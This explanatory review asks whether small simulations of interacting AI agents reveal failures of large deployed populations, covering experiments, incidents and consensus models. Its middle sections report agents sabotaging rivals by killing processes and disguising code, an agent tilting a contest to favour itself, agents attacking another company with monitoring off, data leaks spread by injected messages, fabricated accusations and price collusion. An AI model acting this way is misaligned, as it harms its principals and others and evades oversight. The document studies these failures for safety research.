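# Can small simulations of AI agents reveal the failures of large deployed populations?

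## Laboratory and deployed populations of AI agents

Researchers use multi-agent simulation to study how AI agents behave when they interact. They place a group of agents in a simulated setting, such as a virtual town, a mock market or a shared code repository, let them run for hours or days, and record what happens. They do this because agents working for companies and private users increasingly meet other agents, and testing each agent alone misses the effects of those interactions. The groups in these experiments are small and short-lived, whereas deployed agents number in the millions, run for months, come from many developers and deal with people. How far the findings apply to deployed populations is an open question, and the answer may well differ between kinds of failure.

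### Agents, interaction and system-level failure

An AI agent, in the sense that matters here, is a large language model together with software that runs it in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, break the loop into three steps: plan how to make progress on a task, act with the tools available, observe the outcome, and then start again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop and does not count as an agent. The language model inside is the agent's base model. Many agents can share one base model, and they then differ only in their instructions, their tools and what has happened to them so far. The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. (Words like "plan" describe outputs that would count as planning if a person produced them. They carry no claim about what goes on inside the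 model.)

Two agents interact when the behaviour of one can depend on what the other does. They can interact through a message, a structured request from one program to another, or a file that both read and write, even if nobody designed the connection. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare, apart from coding tools that hand sub-tasks to worker agents. But agents working for different employees could already interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases, and consumers' agents had begun to use services that firms offer to customers.

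A system-level failure is a harmful outcome of agents' interaction that tests of each agent alone do not show. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a simple case. Researchers asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that polled the system thirty times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs. A single agent with the system to itself could probably poll at that rate without doing harm, so testing that agent alone would not have revealed the problem, which comes from all the agents polling at once.

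*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) was the first broad survey of the risks from interacting AI agents. It sorts the failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

A laboratory population is a group of AI agents that researchers run together for a limited time in a setting they built. The deployed ecosystem is all the AI agents in real use that can affect one another, together with the people and services they deal with. The two differ in size and in who governs them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet in the open with no central authority, which is where failures appear "at population scale". A laboratory population almost always falls in the first group, whatever it is meant to represent, because one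 research team chooses every agent and every rule. The deployed ecosystem contains all three arrangements.

So can a failure that arises among millions of varied agents over months show up among a few dozen agents over a few hours?

### How many agents, and for how long

The best-known laboratory population is Smallville, a game-like town of 25 characters described in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a social media platform with a million users. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five parallel towns of ten agents each, with the same roles and rules but different base models. *Red-teaming a network of agents* (Microsoft Research, 2026) is closer to real use, since it covers a live platform inside the company where each agent acts for a particular person.

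Moltbook is a social network whose members are all AI agents, which post, comment and vote in topical forums. It opened in January 2026, and Meta later bought it. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, put the number of agents at about 2.6 million.

| Population | Agents | Duration | Base models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville (Park and colleagues) | 25 | 2 days of game time | 1 | None during the test |
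| OASIS, largest run (Yang and colleagues) | 1,000,196 | 60 steps of 3 simulated minutes | 1 | None |
| Agents with conflicting instructions (Anthropic) | 3 | 4 hours | 1 per run | None |
| Agents building a computer game (Anthropic) | 10 to 80 | 12 hours | 1 per run | None |
| Emergence World (Akkil and colleagues) | 10 in each of 5 worlds | 15 days | 1 in four worlds, 4 in the fifth | None |
| Internal platform (Microsoft Research) | More than 100 | Weeks | Several, all GPT models | A human principal behind each agent |
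| Moltbook (Li and colleagues) | About 2.6 million registered | Since January 2026 | Various | None as members |

The large population figures need care because they can include agents that do nothing. In the million-agent run of OASIS, the simulator activated each ordinary agent with a probability of 0.01 per step. Over 60 steps, that is an average of 0.6 turns per agent, and since 0.99 to the power of 60 is about 0.55, more than half of the million probably never acted. The 196 core agents, which had many followers, averaged six turns. Per agent, this is by far the shortest run in the table. Moltbook has a similar gap between registered and active agents. Li and colleagues record tens of thousands of posts a day. Even if every post came from a different agent, fewer than 4 per cent of the registered agents posted on any given day, though others may have commented or voted.

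None of the laboratory populations is both large and long-running, mostly because of cost. Every turn of every agent requires a call to a language model. Park and colleagues spent thousands of dollars and several real days simulating two game days with 25 agents. The OASIS run occupied 24 high-end graphics processors for up to a week and covered three simulated hours. Project Sid placed about 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft for four hours, according to Akkil and colleagues. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* gives an outside observer's account of the AI Village, which started with four agents and had been running for roughly a year.

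A rough way to compare populations is to multiply the number of agents by the hours they run. Eighty agents running for twelve hours amount to 960 agent-hours, and one of the Emergence World towns totals at most 3,600. A million agents running for six months would total more than four billion. No plausible research budget could close that gap, so researchers who use laboratory populations to study the deployed ecosystem have to extrapolate from the small case to the large one.

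The last two columns of the table show gaps that more funding alone would not close. Most of these populations run on a single base model, and only the fifth Emergence World town mixes models from different developers. Only Microsoft's platform has people with a stake in what their agents do.

### External validity

An experiment's external validity is the degree to which its findings hold outside it. A standard example in this field is an agent that plays greedily in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each side gains by betraying the other and both lose if both betray. The game cannot show whether the same agent would be greedy in a real negotiation over resources, however carefully researchers run it.

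The example comes from Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. The report is from Gradient Institute, the Australian group that also produced the 2026 report on governance. Its authors call simulation the workhorse of testing before deployment, because an agent's behaviour depends on its history with other agents and no set of one-off prompts can cover the possible histories. They then list the simplifications that make a simulation feasible and that also limit what it shows:

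- A test of one agent design in isolation can miss failures that only a group produces, such as many similar agents failing on the same input.
- A short menu of tools can hide an agent's inability to choose sensibly from a long one.
- Game-like scenarios leave out the complexity of real coordination, and an agent's choices in one setting may not carry over to another.
- A brief run can end before the agents have adapted to each other's strategies.
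- Tidy, structured inputs can conceal trouble with the disorderly information that agents meet in practice.

A more complex simulation resembles real systems in general more closely, but is harder to adjust to match a particular one. Results also depend on small details of the agents. Reid and colleagues argue that rewording an agent's prompt or adding a tool in effect means testing a different agent. If that is right, findings go out of date, since the companies that run deployed agents change prompts, tools and base models all the time.

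Their numerical remedy is a safety factor. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of simulated runs, the tester multiplies *p* by some number *n* to estimate the likely rate in deployment. With a factor of five, a failure seen in 2 per cent of runs has an expected rate of 10 per cent. The factor should be larger where the simulation matches reality less closely. This is a sensible precaution, but it has two weaknesses as an estimate. Choosing *n* requires knowing how well the simulation matches deployment, which is what the tester is unsure of. And if a failure never occurred in the simulation, its estimated rate is zero whatever the factor.

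Simulation is also only the first stage of the testing that Reid and colleagues recommend. The next stages are tests in a realistic but sealed-off environment, then a small pilot with extra human oversight, then full deployment with monitoring. Each stage checks the assumptions of the one before, although close supervision in a pilot can mask coordination problems that appear once that supervision is reduced. The scheme suits a single organisation that controls all the agents involved, which is the case the 2025 report covers. It does not extend easily to the whole deployed ecosystem, because nobody can run a pilot of that.

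### Two kinds of error

A simulation can miss a failure that the deployed ecosystem will have, or produce one that the ecosystem would not have. Most discussion concerns the first error, probably because it is more frightening, but the second is just as possible.

Researchers who run only a small simulation can wrongly conclude that an effect does not exist. In OASIS, Yang and colleagues showed false posts to groups of agents. Earlier votes on a post seemed to have no effect on how 100 agents responded, but with 10,000 agents, an initial dislike clearly affected the responses.

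False findings come mainly from simulations that are more uniform than real deployments. In one Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment on the same base model, and 18 of them gave a code branch the same name. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models, so some of the conformity in such a run comes from the set-up. It still expects deployed agents to behave more alike than people would.

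In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of simulations of human society. They argue that language models tend to act as an "average persona" that can match the typical human response but leaves out most of the variation around it, so patterns among the agents may be artefacts of the model. Of the 21 studies they reviewed, fewer than half explicitly checked how much the agents' behaviour varied, and most of those that did found less variety than among people. This criticism applies only partly to simulations used to study AI agents. Too little variety is a defect when agents stand in for people, but when the agents themselves are being studied it may be accurate, and it misleads only if deployed agents are more varied than those in the laboratory.

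The two errors call for different checks. A longer or larger run may reveal a failure that a short one missed, but a false finding can persist however often the simulation is repeated, because each run reproduces the conditions that caused it. Akkil and colleagues ran each of their towns several times and saw the same broad outcome each time, which is good evidence that the outcome is stable in that town but little evidence about other settings. To expose a false finding, researchers have to change the set-up or compare it with records from real use. A single experiment can make both errors. For example, ten copies of one model, run for a day, may agree with each other more than deployed agents would and stop long before a slow failure has had time to develop.

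### Where the gap comes from

Seven differences between laboratory populations and the deployed ecosystem can each hide a failure or create a false one.

- Number of agents: a finite-size effect is a difference in collective behaviour that is due only to the number of agents being limited, and it can make a small group behave unlike a large one even when every agent is the same.
- Elapsed time: some processes, such as the build-up of memories, habits and reputations, need longer than the experiment lasts.
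- Rarity: a failure that strikes once in a million interactions will probably not occur in a run of a few thousand.
- Mix of agents: a monoculture, a population whose members share a base model or design, tends to err together, while agents from different developers may clash in ways that no group of copies can show.
- Pattern of contacts: the interaction network, meaning which agents deal with which others, affects how far an error travels, and a forum that every agent reads is a poor copy of most real networks.
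- Missing people: people correct agents, exploit them and give them conflicting orders, and most laboratory populations contain nobody who could do any of this.
- Reactions to published results: developers, users and attackers may read about a simulated failure and change what they do, an effect known as reflexivity, so that the prediction alters the behaviour it predicts.

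## Failures that three to a hundred agents already show

Small laboratory populations, some with only three or four agents, have already produced several system-level failures. This is the best argument for running small experiments, because it shows that a group can fail in ways that matter even when it lacks most of what the deployed ecosystem has. It is much harder to learn from such experiments how often the same failures happen in real use and how much harm they do there.

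### Three agents on one server

Anthropic published the clearest of these experiments in August 2026. The researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one Python back end, the part of an application that runs on a server. The program was on a shared machine, and each copy worked from its own. The researchers told each copy to translate the program into a different programming language (the targets included Rust, TypeScript and Go) and did not mention the other two copies. The tasks were incompatible because the program could end up in only one language. Each episode ran for up to four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes with each of several Claude models.

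Every model soon treated the interference as deliberate. To sabotage each other's work and protect their own, the agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept killing rival processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Running a single agent on the same task would not have revealed this conflict.

The researchers sorted the episodes into four kinds. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, one of the newer models, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or did not settle, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

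The agents typically reached a truce by recognising that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They then removed their malicious code, left apologies in the project's files and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they agreed to a performance contest between the languages instead, and the losers abandoned their instructions. In one of these, the Rust agent considered in its reasoning which measures would look neutral but still favour Rust. A truce of this kind is better than a lockout, but two of the three principals don't get the work they asked for, and none of the three made that decision.

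The 98 per cent figure also does not measure how an episode began. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout and made peace. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action more quickly.

### The incident that came first

Anthropic writes that behaviour in real deployment inspired the experiment. It does not identify the incident, but a likely candidate appears in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published two months earlier. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic had found one case of what it calls a "multiagent turf war". Agents were working on mathematics problems, and a fault in the surrounding software sometimes started several of them in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could call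 the model. Many of them killed the processes of the agents they shared with. Some tried to protect their own processes by launching decoys or using misleading process names.

If the experiment was modeled on this incident, it reproduced a known failure and added repetition and a comparison between models, which one incident could not provide. However, the mathematics agents had no incompatible goals and only shared a workspace by accident, which suggests that competition for resources can be enough to start a fight. The conflicting instructions in the experiment may have made the fight occur more reliably without being necessary for it.

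The incident involved Mythos 5, even though that model had the best record in the laboratory. Part of the explanation may be that the experiment counted endings, and agents can fight before they reach a truce. Confusion may also have contributed. Some agents wrote as if a safety filter that scanned their reasoning had killed their processes, when other agents had done it, and an agent can't offer a truce to another agent it hasn't noticed. The internal users also worked with earlier versions of the model, which may have behaved differently. A reader who knew only the 98 per cent figure would probably have underestimated the risk in that shared directory.

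Other failures have appeared before developers tested for them. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents coordinated through channels that nobody had set up for them, and one cited its peers' actions in its reasoning as grounds for continuing. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for that evaluation and was using models with reduced refusals, so the conditions were far from those of ordinary use. Anderson points out that researchers, including Hammond and colleagues in their survey of multi-agent risks, had predicted failures of this type. Yet the tests that developers publish with new models contained almost nothing on group behaviour. Hardly anyone had run the relevant small simulations, so they had not given false reassurance in this case.

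### A live platform with weeks of history

In April 2026, Microsoft Research deliberately attacked its internal platform, where more than 100 agents had spent weeks posting in a forum, exchanging private messages, trading goods and voting on each other's contributions. A timer activated each agent every few minutes. The platform's protections included a 30-minute wait between posts and restricted tools for agents with low reputations.

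In one test, the researchers sent a single harmful message to one agent in a group of six. It reached all six, and each disclosed its principal's private data before passing the message on. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 language model calls, which the agents' principals paid for.

In another test, an agent posted a false accusation against another agent. The poster's principal had neither written nor approved it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of those agents made up supporting details. One agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. The number of comments overstates how broad the reaction was, because one agent wrote 108 of them and the other 41 averaged fewer than five each. Still, 42 agents is a large share of a platform this size.

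The same history that made the accusation credible also produced some resistance. One agent's statement about privacy became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Researchers who start every run with fresh agents would record the successful attacks but miss the later refusals, and might overestimate how vulnerable agents are after a few weeks together.

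### Did resistance disappear at larger scale?

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) was an earlier and more conventional laboratory study from Microsoft. It simulated a market in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for restaurants or building contractors. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. All the data were synthetic, and the researchers ran each experiment five times. They measured a customer's gain as the value of the order minus its price. An order that missed any requirement had no value, so the customer lost the money.

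The buying agents usually accepted the first offer they received, so a fast reply gave 10 to 30 times as much advantage as a better offer. They also did worse when they had more options. In the larger restaurant market, when the search tool returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues describe this as performance degrading with scale, but the number of search results increased while the number of agents stayed the same.

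Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* post warns that a preference for early offers could push businesses to compete on speed at the expense of quality. That would be a system-level failure, but it is only a prediction, because the simulated market was static and businesses had no chance to learn that responding faster gave them an advantage.

The researchers also let some businesses try to manipulate the buyers. Microsoft reports that a Claude Sonnet model resisted every attempt, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable only to the most aggressive kind. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the strongest attacks redirected all payments to the dishonest business.

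*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, compares these results with the platform test. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was "nearly immune" in the marketplace, but that even GPT-5 struggled once they scaled up to a network. If so, a model could pass a small simulation and fail in a large population only because of size, which would be a serious problem for the whole method.

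The evidence does not support that reading. The marketplace had up to 400 agents, so it was probably larger than the platform. The comparison is also between different models, since the platform ran only GPT models and Microsoft lists no manipulation results for GPT-5 in the marketplace. GPT-4o was used in both studies and had already failed in the marketplace. Huang and colleagues also write that messages passed through more than 100 agents, whereas Microsoft Research had reported six agents and more than 100 model calls.

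A more plausible explanation is the difference in setting. In the marketplace, a customer's agent talked to businesses, paid and was finished. On the platform, any agent could write to any other, and each kept a memory of earlier exchanges. A message can spread from agent to agent only if the agents that receive it can forward it, and the marketplace gave them very few chances to do so, regardless of its size.

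### Why so few agents were enough

The researchers could find these failures in small groups largely because they created the conditions for conflict themselves, which takes only two agents. They gave the agents incompatible instructions, guaranteeing a conflict that might arise only occasionally among deployed agents. They also put the agents on a shared machine, where the conflict had consequences because each agent could undo what the others had done.

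Small groups can also fail when information is divided among their members. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire, and spread the relevant facts among them. The facts that all four held pointed to the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups running on other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100 per cent. This is unusually good evidence of a system-level failure, because the same model that failed in a group succeeded alone. Anthropic also saw identical choices, price collusion and stalled teamwork in groups of 80 agents or fewer.

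Reputation is harder to supply by hand. The false accusation on Microsoft's platform needed an audience, a voting system and an agent that others already trusted, and that trust had taken weeks to develop. Researchers could save time by writing a fictional history into the agents' memories, but they would then be choosing what the agents had learned from each other, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

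So small experiments are well suited to finding failures that involve a few agents at a time and have a cause researchers can set up directly. They may not find failures that depend on large numbers of agents or slow change.

### From possible to frequent

One clear case, typical or not, is enough to show that agents which behave well alone can behave badly together. Estimating how often they fail also requires knowing how often dangerous situations arise. If *q* is the share of deployments in which agents get into a given kind of dangerous situation and *p* is the share of those situations that end in failure, the failure rate is *q* × *p*, summed over all kinds of situation. An experiment like the one with three agents on a server measures only *p*, because the researchers create the situation every time, which sets *q* to 1.

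Suppose, for illustration, that agents with conflicting tasks fight in 90 per cent of cases. If one deployment in 100,000 brings such agents together, a million deployments will contain about nine fights. If one in 1,000 does, there will be about 900. Running more episodes would make the 90 per cent figure more precise, but it would not help estimate how often deployments bring such agents together.

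Even *p* is less general than it looks, because all 120 episodes per model used the same conflict over the same program, and real principals will disagree about many other things.

Records from real deployments could in principle supply *q*. Anthropic reports that its monitoring flagged Mythos 5 getting around restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of completions (single outputs of the model), and that agents killed each other's processes even less often. But most of those completions presumably came from agents with no other agent nearby. The share of accidentally shared workspaces that ended in a fight would be more useful, but calculating it requires the total number of such workspaces, which Anthropic does not give.

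The same problem affects rates that look exact. Huang and colleagues also ran one-to-one negotiations over coffee beans. When GPT-5 traded with itself 1,000 times under ordinary instructions, both sides gained every time. The researchers then gave the buyers strange tactics that a language model had derived from Wikipedia articles. Against these buyers, GPT-5 accepted a loss in 0.5 per cent of trades, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2 per cent and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1 per cent. The rate in a real market would depend on how many buyers used such tactics, which the experiment was not designed to measure.

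Deliberate attacks add another difficulty, because researchers look for the ones that work. Microsoft Research presents its findings as case studies, without overall success rates, and calls for controlled benchmarks to quantify the risks. *Agents of Chaos*, another set of case studies with continuously running agents, says there is limited evidence about which failures emerge in practice.

Severity is at least as uncertain, since it often depends on limits that somebody chose for other reasons. The fights between Claude models damaged a test program on a test server. The same behaviour on a hospital's booking system would be far worse, unless staff noticed and stopped it within minutes. On Microsoft's platform, the message stopped circulating only when the agents reached their action limits. With higher limits, it would probably have circulated longer and cost the principals more.

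## How group decisions change with the number of agents

The clearest evidence of finite-size effects comes from simple games in which a group of identical agents must agree on one of two options. Researchers have run these games with groups of two to 100,000 agents.

### The naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how a group arrives at a convention, such as a shared word, with nobody in charge. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used this version:

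1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent adds the two words and the result to its memory, which holds only its last five interactions.
5. The program picks another pair, and so on.

The prompt sets the goal of earning as many points as possible. It does not mention a wider population, so agents have no incentive to seek agreement beyond the current pair. Memories start out empty, so an agent's first choice shows its base model's existing leaning. A run counts as agreed once 98 per cent of recent interactions are matches.

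The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (a Qwen model) on eleven word pairs known to bring out bias in language models. To simulate large groups, they drew each choice from the model's recorded probabilities instead of calling the model every time.

Groups of 24 agents often settled on an option that the agents' individual leanings would not have suggested. GPT-4o and Llama behaved alike on three word pairs. Their agents individually leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and interaction amplified the leaning. The agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African". They leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but their groups more often settled on "gay". Groups running different models can also settle on different options even when their agents start with nearly the same leanings. Given "her" and "his", QwQ and Phi-4 groups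 settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

### From a coin toss to near certainty

Flint and colleagues found that, for every model and word pair, the share of runs ending on the group's favoured word rose with the number of agents. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share ending on "African" rose from 0.626 in the smallest groups to 0.720, then 0.981, and finally 1.00 in the largest.

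The group size at which the outcome becomes certain varies widely. Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall" always ended on the same word, even in groups of two. QwQ groups choosing between "Black" and "White" still showed finite-size effects at about 10,000 agents. Size can also change the kind of bias. The Llama reversal from "straight" to "gay" appears only in groups of six or more, so an experiment with four agents would not have shown it.

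Small groups are unpredictable because the first few choices strongly affect the outcome. If each agent is equally likely to start with either word, the share choosing one word will typically differ from 50 per cent by 50/√*N* percentage points, where *N* is the number of agents. For 24 agents, that is about 10 points. With a lead that large, the more common word soon fills most of the agents' short memories and the group settles on it, sometimes when larger groups would drop it. For a million agents, the typical difference is only 0.05 points, so the outcome depends on how agents respond, on average, to what is in their memories. Even a slight tendency to favour one word can lead the whole population to adopt it if the tendency persists round after round.

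A mean-field model, in which every agent responds to the average of the whole population, describes the limit of a very large group. Flint and colleagues sort agents by memory state, meaning the exact sequence of words in an agent's memory. If *x*ₖ is the share of agents in state *k*, then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The first term is a loss, because an agent that interacts gets a new memory and leaves its old state. The double sum is the gain from agents moving into state *k*. An agent in state *i* meets one in state *j* with probability *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, and the first agent then moves into state *k* with probability *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*). The equation has no random terms and does not include *N*, so the same starting mix always leads to the same result.

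Full agreement on either word is a resting point of this equation. For most combinations of model and word pair, either both resting points are stable or only the favoured word's is. If both are stable, the starting mix determines which one the population reaches, and a population that starts with empty memories settles on the favoured word.

Small Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more", agree on a word, but groups above a certain size stay mixed. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint et al., 2026) used the same recorded choices to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents. When any agent could meet any other, no Llama run reached agreement on either pair, while every run of the other 42 combinations of model and word pair did. A small experiment with Llama on these two pairs would therefore show agreement that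 doesn't occur in large populations.

Chance can still affect the outcome with 1,000 agents. Passaro and colleagues found that when GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he", "she" won 95 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and every run in larger groups.

### When agreement is a lottery

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, uses population genetics to explain how large a group must be before a preference outweighs luck. In population genetics, a gene variant can take over a population because it has an advantage (selection) or by chance (drift).

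In Tanaka's model, each agent holds a probability for each label. A randomly chosen speaker draws one label according to its probabilities and sends it, and the listener moves its own probabilities a fraction *a* of the way towards that label. A speaker with probabilities of 50–50 still sends a definite label, so the listener adjusts towards a label chosen at random and becomes a little more likely to send that label itself. These random shifts can build up until the whole group agrees, even though no agent started with a preference.

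Now suppose that every speaker has a slight bias *s* towards one label. The probability that this label wins is roughly

1/(1 + e^(−*Ns*/*a*))

and preference starts to outweigh luck when *N* reaches about *a*/*s*. As an illustration, take *s* = 0.01, which raises the odds of sending the favoured label by about 1 per cent, and *a* = 0.5. The crossover is then at 50 agents. The favoured label wins about 54 per cent of runs with 8 agents, 73 per cent with 50 and practically all of them with 800.

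Tanaka saw the same pattern in GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". Groups of 8 chose different winners from run to run, while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat". So agreement in a small group is weak evidence that the agents weighed the options, or even that they shared a bias. A researcher who runs a small group only once may mistake a chance result for a convention.

### Following a visible majority

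In the naming game, agents learn about the group only from the partners they meet. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) studied agents that can see everyone's choices. Half the agents start with one meaningless label and half with another. At each step, the program picks one agent, shows it a list of all the other agents' current labels and asks it to choose one. The agents have no memory, earn no reward and receive no instruction to follow the majority.

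Let *m* be the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second, so that it runs from −1 to 1. For nine of the ten models (GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception), the probability that an agent chooses the first option closely followed the rule

*P*(*m*) = (tanh(*bm*) + 1)/2

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number *b*, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent's choice follows the majority. If *b* is zero, every choice is a coin toss. If it is very large, agents always join the bigger side.

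Suppose 60 of 100 agents hold the first option, so *m* is 0.2. With *b* = 2, tanh(0.4) is about 0.38 and *P* is about 0.69. Agents that update choose the first option 69 per cent of the time, which is more than its current 60 per cent share, so the majority grows. Once it reaches 69 per cent, *m* is 0.38 and *P* rises to 0.82. The growth stops when about 98 per cent of agents hold the first option, because *P* then equals the share. With *b* = 0.8, the same 60–40 split gives a *P* of 0.58, which is less than the current share, so the majority shrinks back towards an even split.

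Near an even split, tanh(*bm*) is almost equal to *bm*, so the rule turns a small lead *m* into a lead of about *bm*. A small lead therefore grows if *b* is above 1 and shrinks toward zero if *b* is below 1.

A *b* above 1 produces a lasting majority, but unanimity requires a higher *b*. Even if all the others hold the first option, an agent still chooses the second with probability 1/(1 + e^(2*b*)), which is 1.8 per cent when *b* is 2. In a group of 50, about one agent dissents at any moment, and often none does. In a population of a million with the same *b*, about 20,000 would dissent, and complete agreement would almost never occur. De Marzo and colleagues put the threshold for full agreement at *b* ≈ ½ ln *N*, which is about 2 for 50 agents, 3.5 for 1,000 and 6.9 for a million.

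They also found that *b* fell in larger groups for most of the models they tested. The falling *b* meets the rising threshold at a critical population size, where the group's behaviour changes qualitatively. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's *b* was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried.

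### Newer models and stuck groups

Newer models may not weaken in the same way. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political. These options have meaning, so the rule needs an extra term *h* for the model's own bias:

*P*(*m*) = (tanh(*b*(*m* + *h*)) + 1)/2

For Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, the researchers measured this curve in groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents, using three opinion pairs. The curve was S-shaped at every size. As groups grew, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the bias tended to shrink. These measurements show how an agent responds to a given majority, so they are less direct than running whole groups of 500 to their conclusion. If the trend continues, agents in larger groups will follow the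 majority at least as closely, and their own bias will matter less.

That could make it easier for a group to get stuck on the option its members would not choose by themselves. Most of the 2026 experiments used 50 agents. When Gemma agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly split consistently settled on the first. Groups that started with 90 per cent on the second almost always stayed there. According to the rule, a group can get stuck in this way when *b* is above 1 and the bias, *h*, is small enough. With *b* = 2, for example, *h* must be below about 0.27. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met the condition for Gemma, and about 30 per cent did for GPT-5 mini.

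A large population is at least as likely as a small one to stay stuck on a bad decision, and probably more so, because the chance swing that could free a group of 50 becomes much rarer as the group grows. Researchers who start every run from an even split will not see this problem at any group size.

### Is the limit in the group or in the reading?

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) argues that the critical population size reflects how well an agent reads a long list of opinions. A majority can sustain itself in a group of any size as long as *b* stays above 1, so a limit on group size can exist only if *b* drops below 1 as the list gets longer.

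Itkin used the 2024 study's prompt to measure the majority force *b* in six models. When three quarters of the listed opinions were the same, agents followed the majority however long the list was. Narrow majorities were harder for some models to follow. As the list grew, *b* fell for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B but stayed at about 1.9 for a DeepSeek model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even narrow majorities at every length. GPT-4o's *b* stopped falling when Itkin added a tally of the two opinions to its prompt.

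The tally result is good evidence that the limit depends on how agents receive the information, but it is less clear that the difficulty lies in reading it. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its performance did not decline as the list grew. Itkin counts this in favour of the perception account because it rules out a general problem with long prompts. But it also suggests that GPT-4o can find the majority in a long list when asked to, and makes less use of that majority when asked for an opinion. The 2024 study by De Marzo and colleagues supports this interpretation, since it found no major difference in simple counting tasks as the lists grew.

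Some of Itkin's estimates are also much higher, such as a limit of about 900 agents for GPT-4o instead of 80. Part of the gap is probably because Itkin defines the limit as the size at which a majority can no longer sustain itself, while the 2024 limit is the size at which unanimity becomes impractical. Under the stricter unanimity standard, even agents whose *b* never changes have a limit of about e^(2*b*) agents, or 55 when *b* is 2.

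For deployed agents, the format in which they see each other's opinions may matter more than either number. An agent in a population of a million will see a vote count, a ranking or a small sample rather than a list of every opinion, so a limit that researchers measured with long lists may not apply.

### How long agreement takes

A large group may take much longer than a small one to reach the same outcome. In the classical naming game, which doesn't use language models, the number of interactions needed to reach consensus grows as *N* to the power 1.5, where *N* is the number of agents. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, ran a version with live language models, a pool of 10,000 words and groups of 50 to 150 agents. The average exponent was 1.28 for Mistral 7B, 1.59 for Phi-3 14B and 1.61 for Llama 3.1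 8B. The researchers warn that this range of group sizes is too narrow to establish how the time grows in much larger groups.

The table compares growth laws from several studies, with time given in rounds. A round has as many steps as there are agents, so the number of rounds reflects how much each agent has to do. The last column applies each law to an increase from 50 agents to a million. This is far beyond the tested sizes, so the figures only illustrate how much the choice of law matters.

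| Process | Growth in rounds | From 50 to 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word naming game, once the outcome is certain (Flint and colleagues) | Levels off | About the same |
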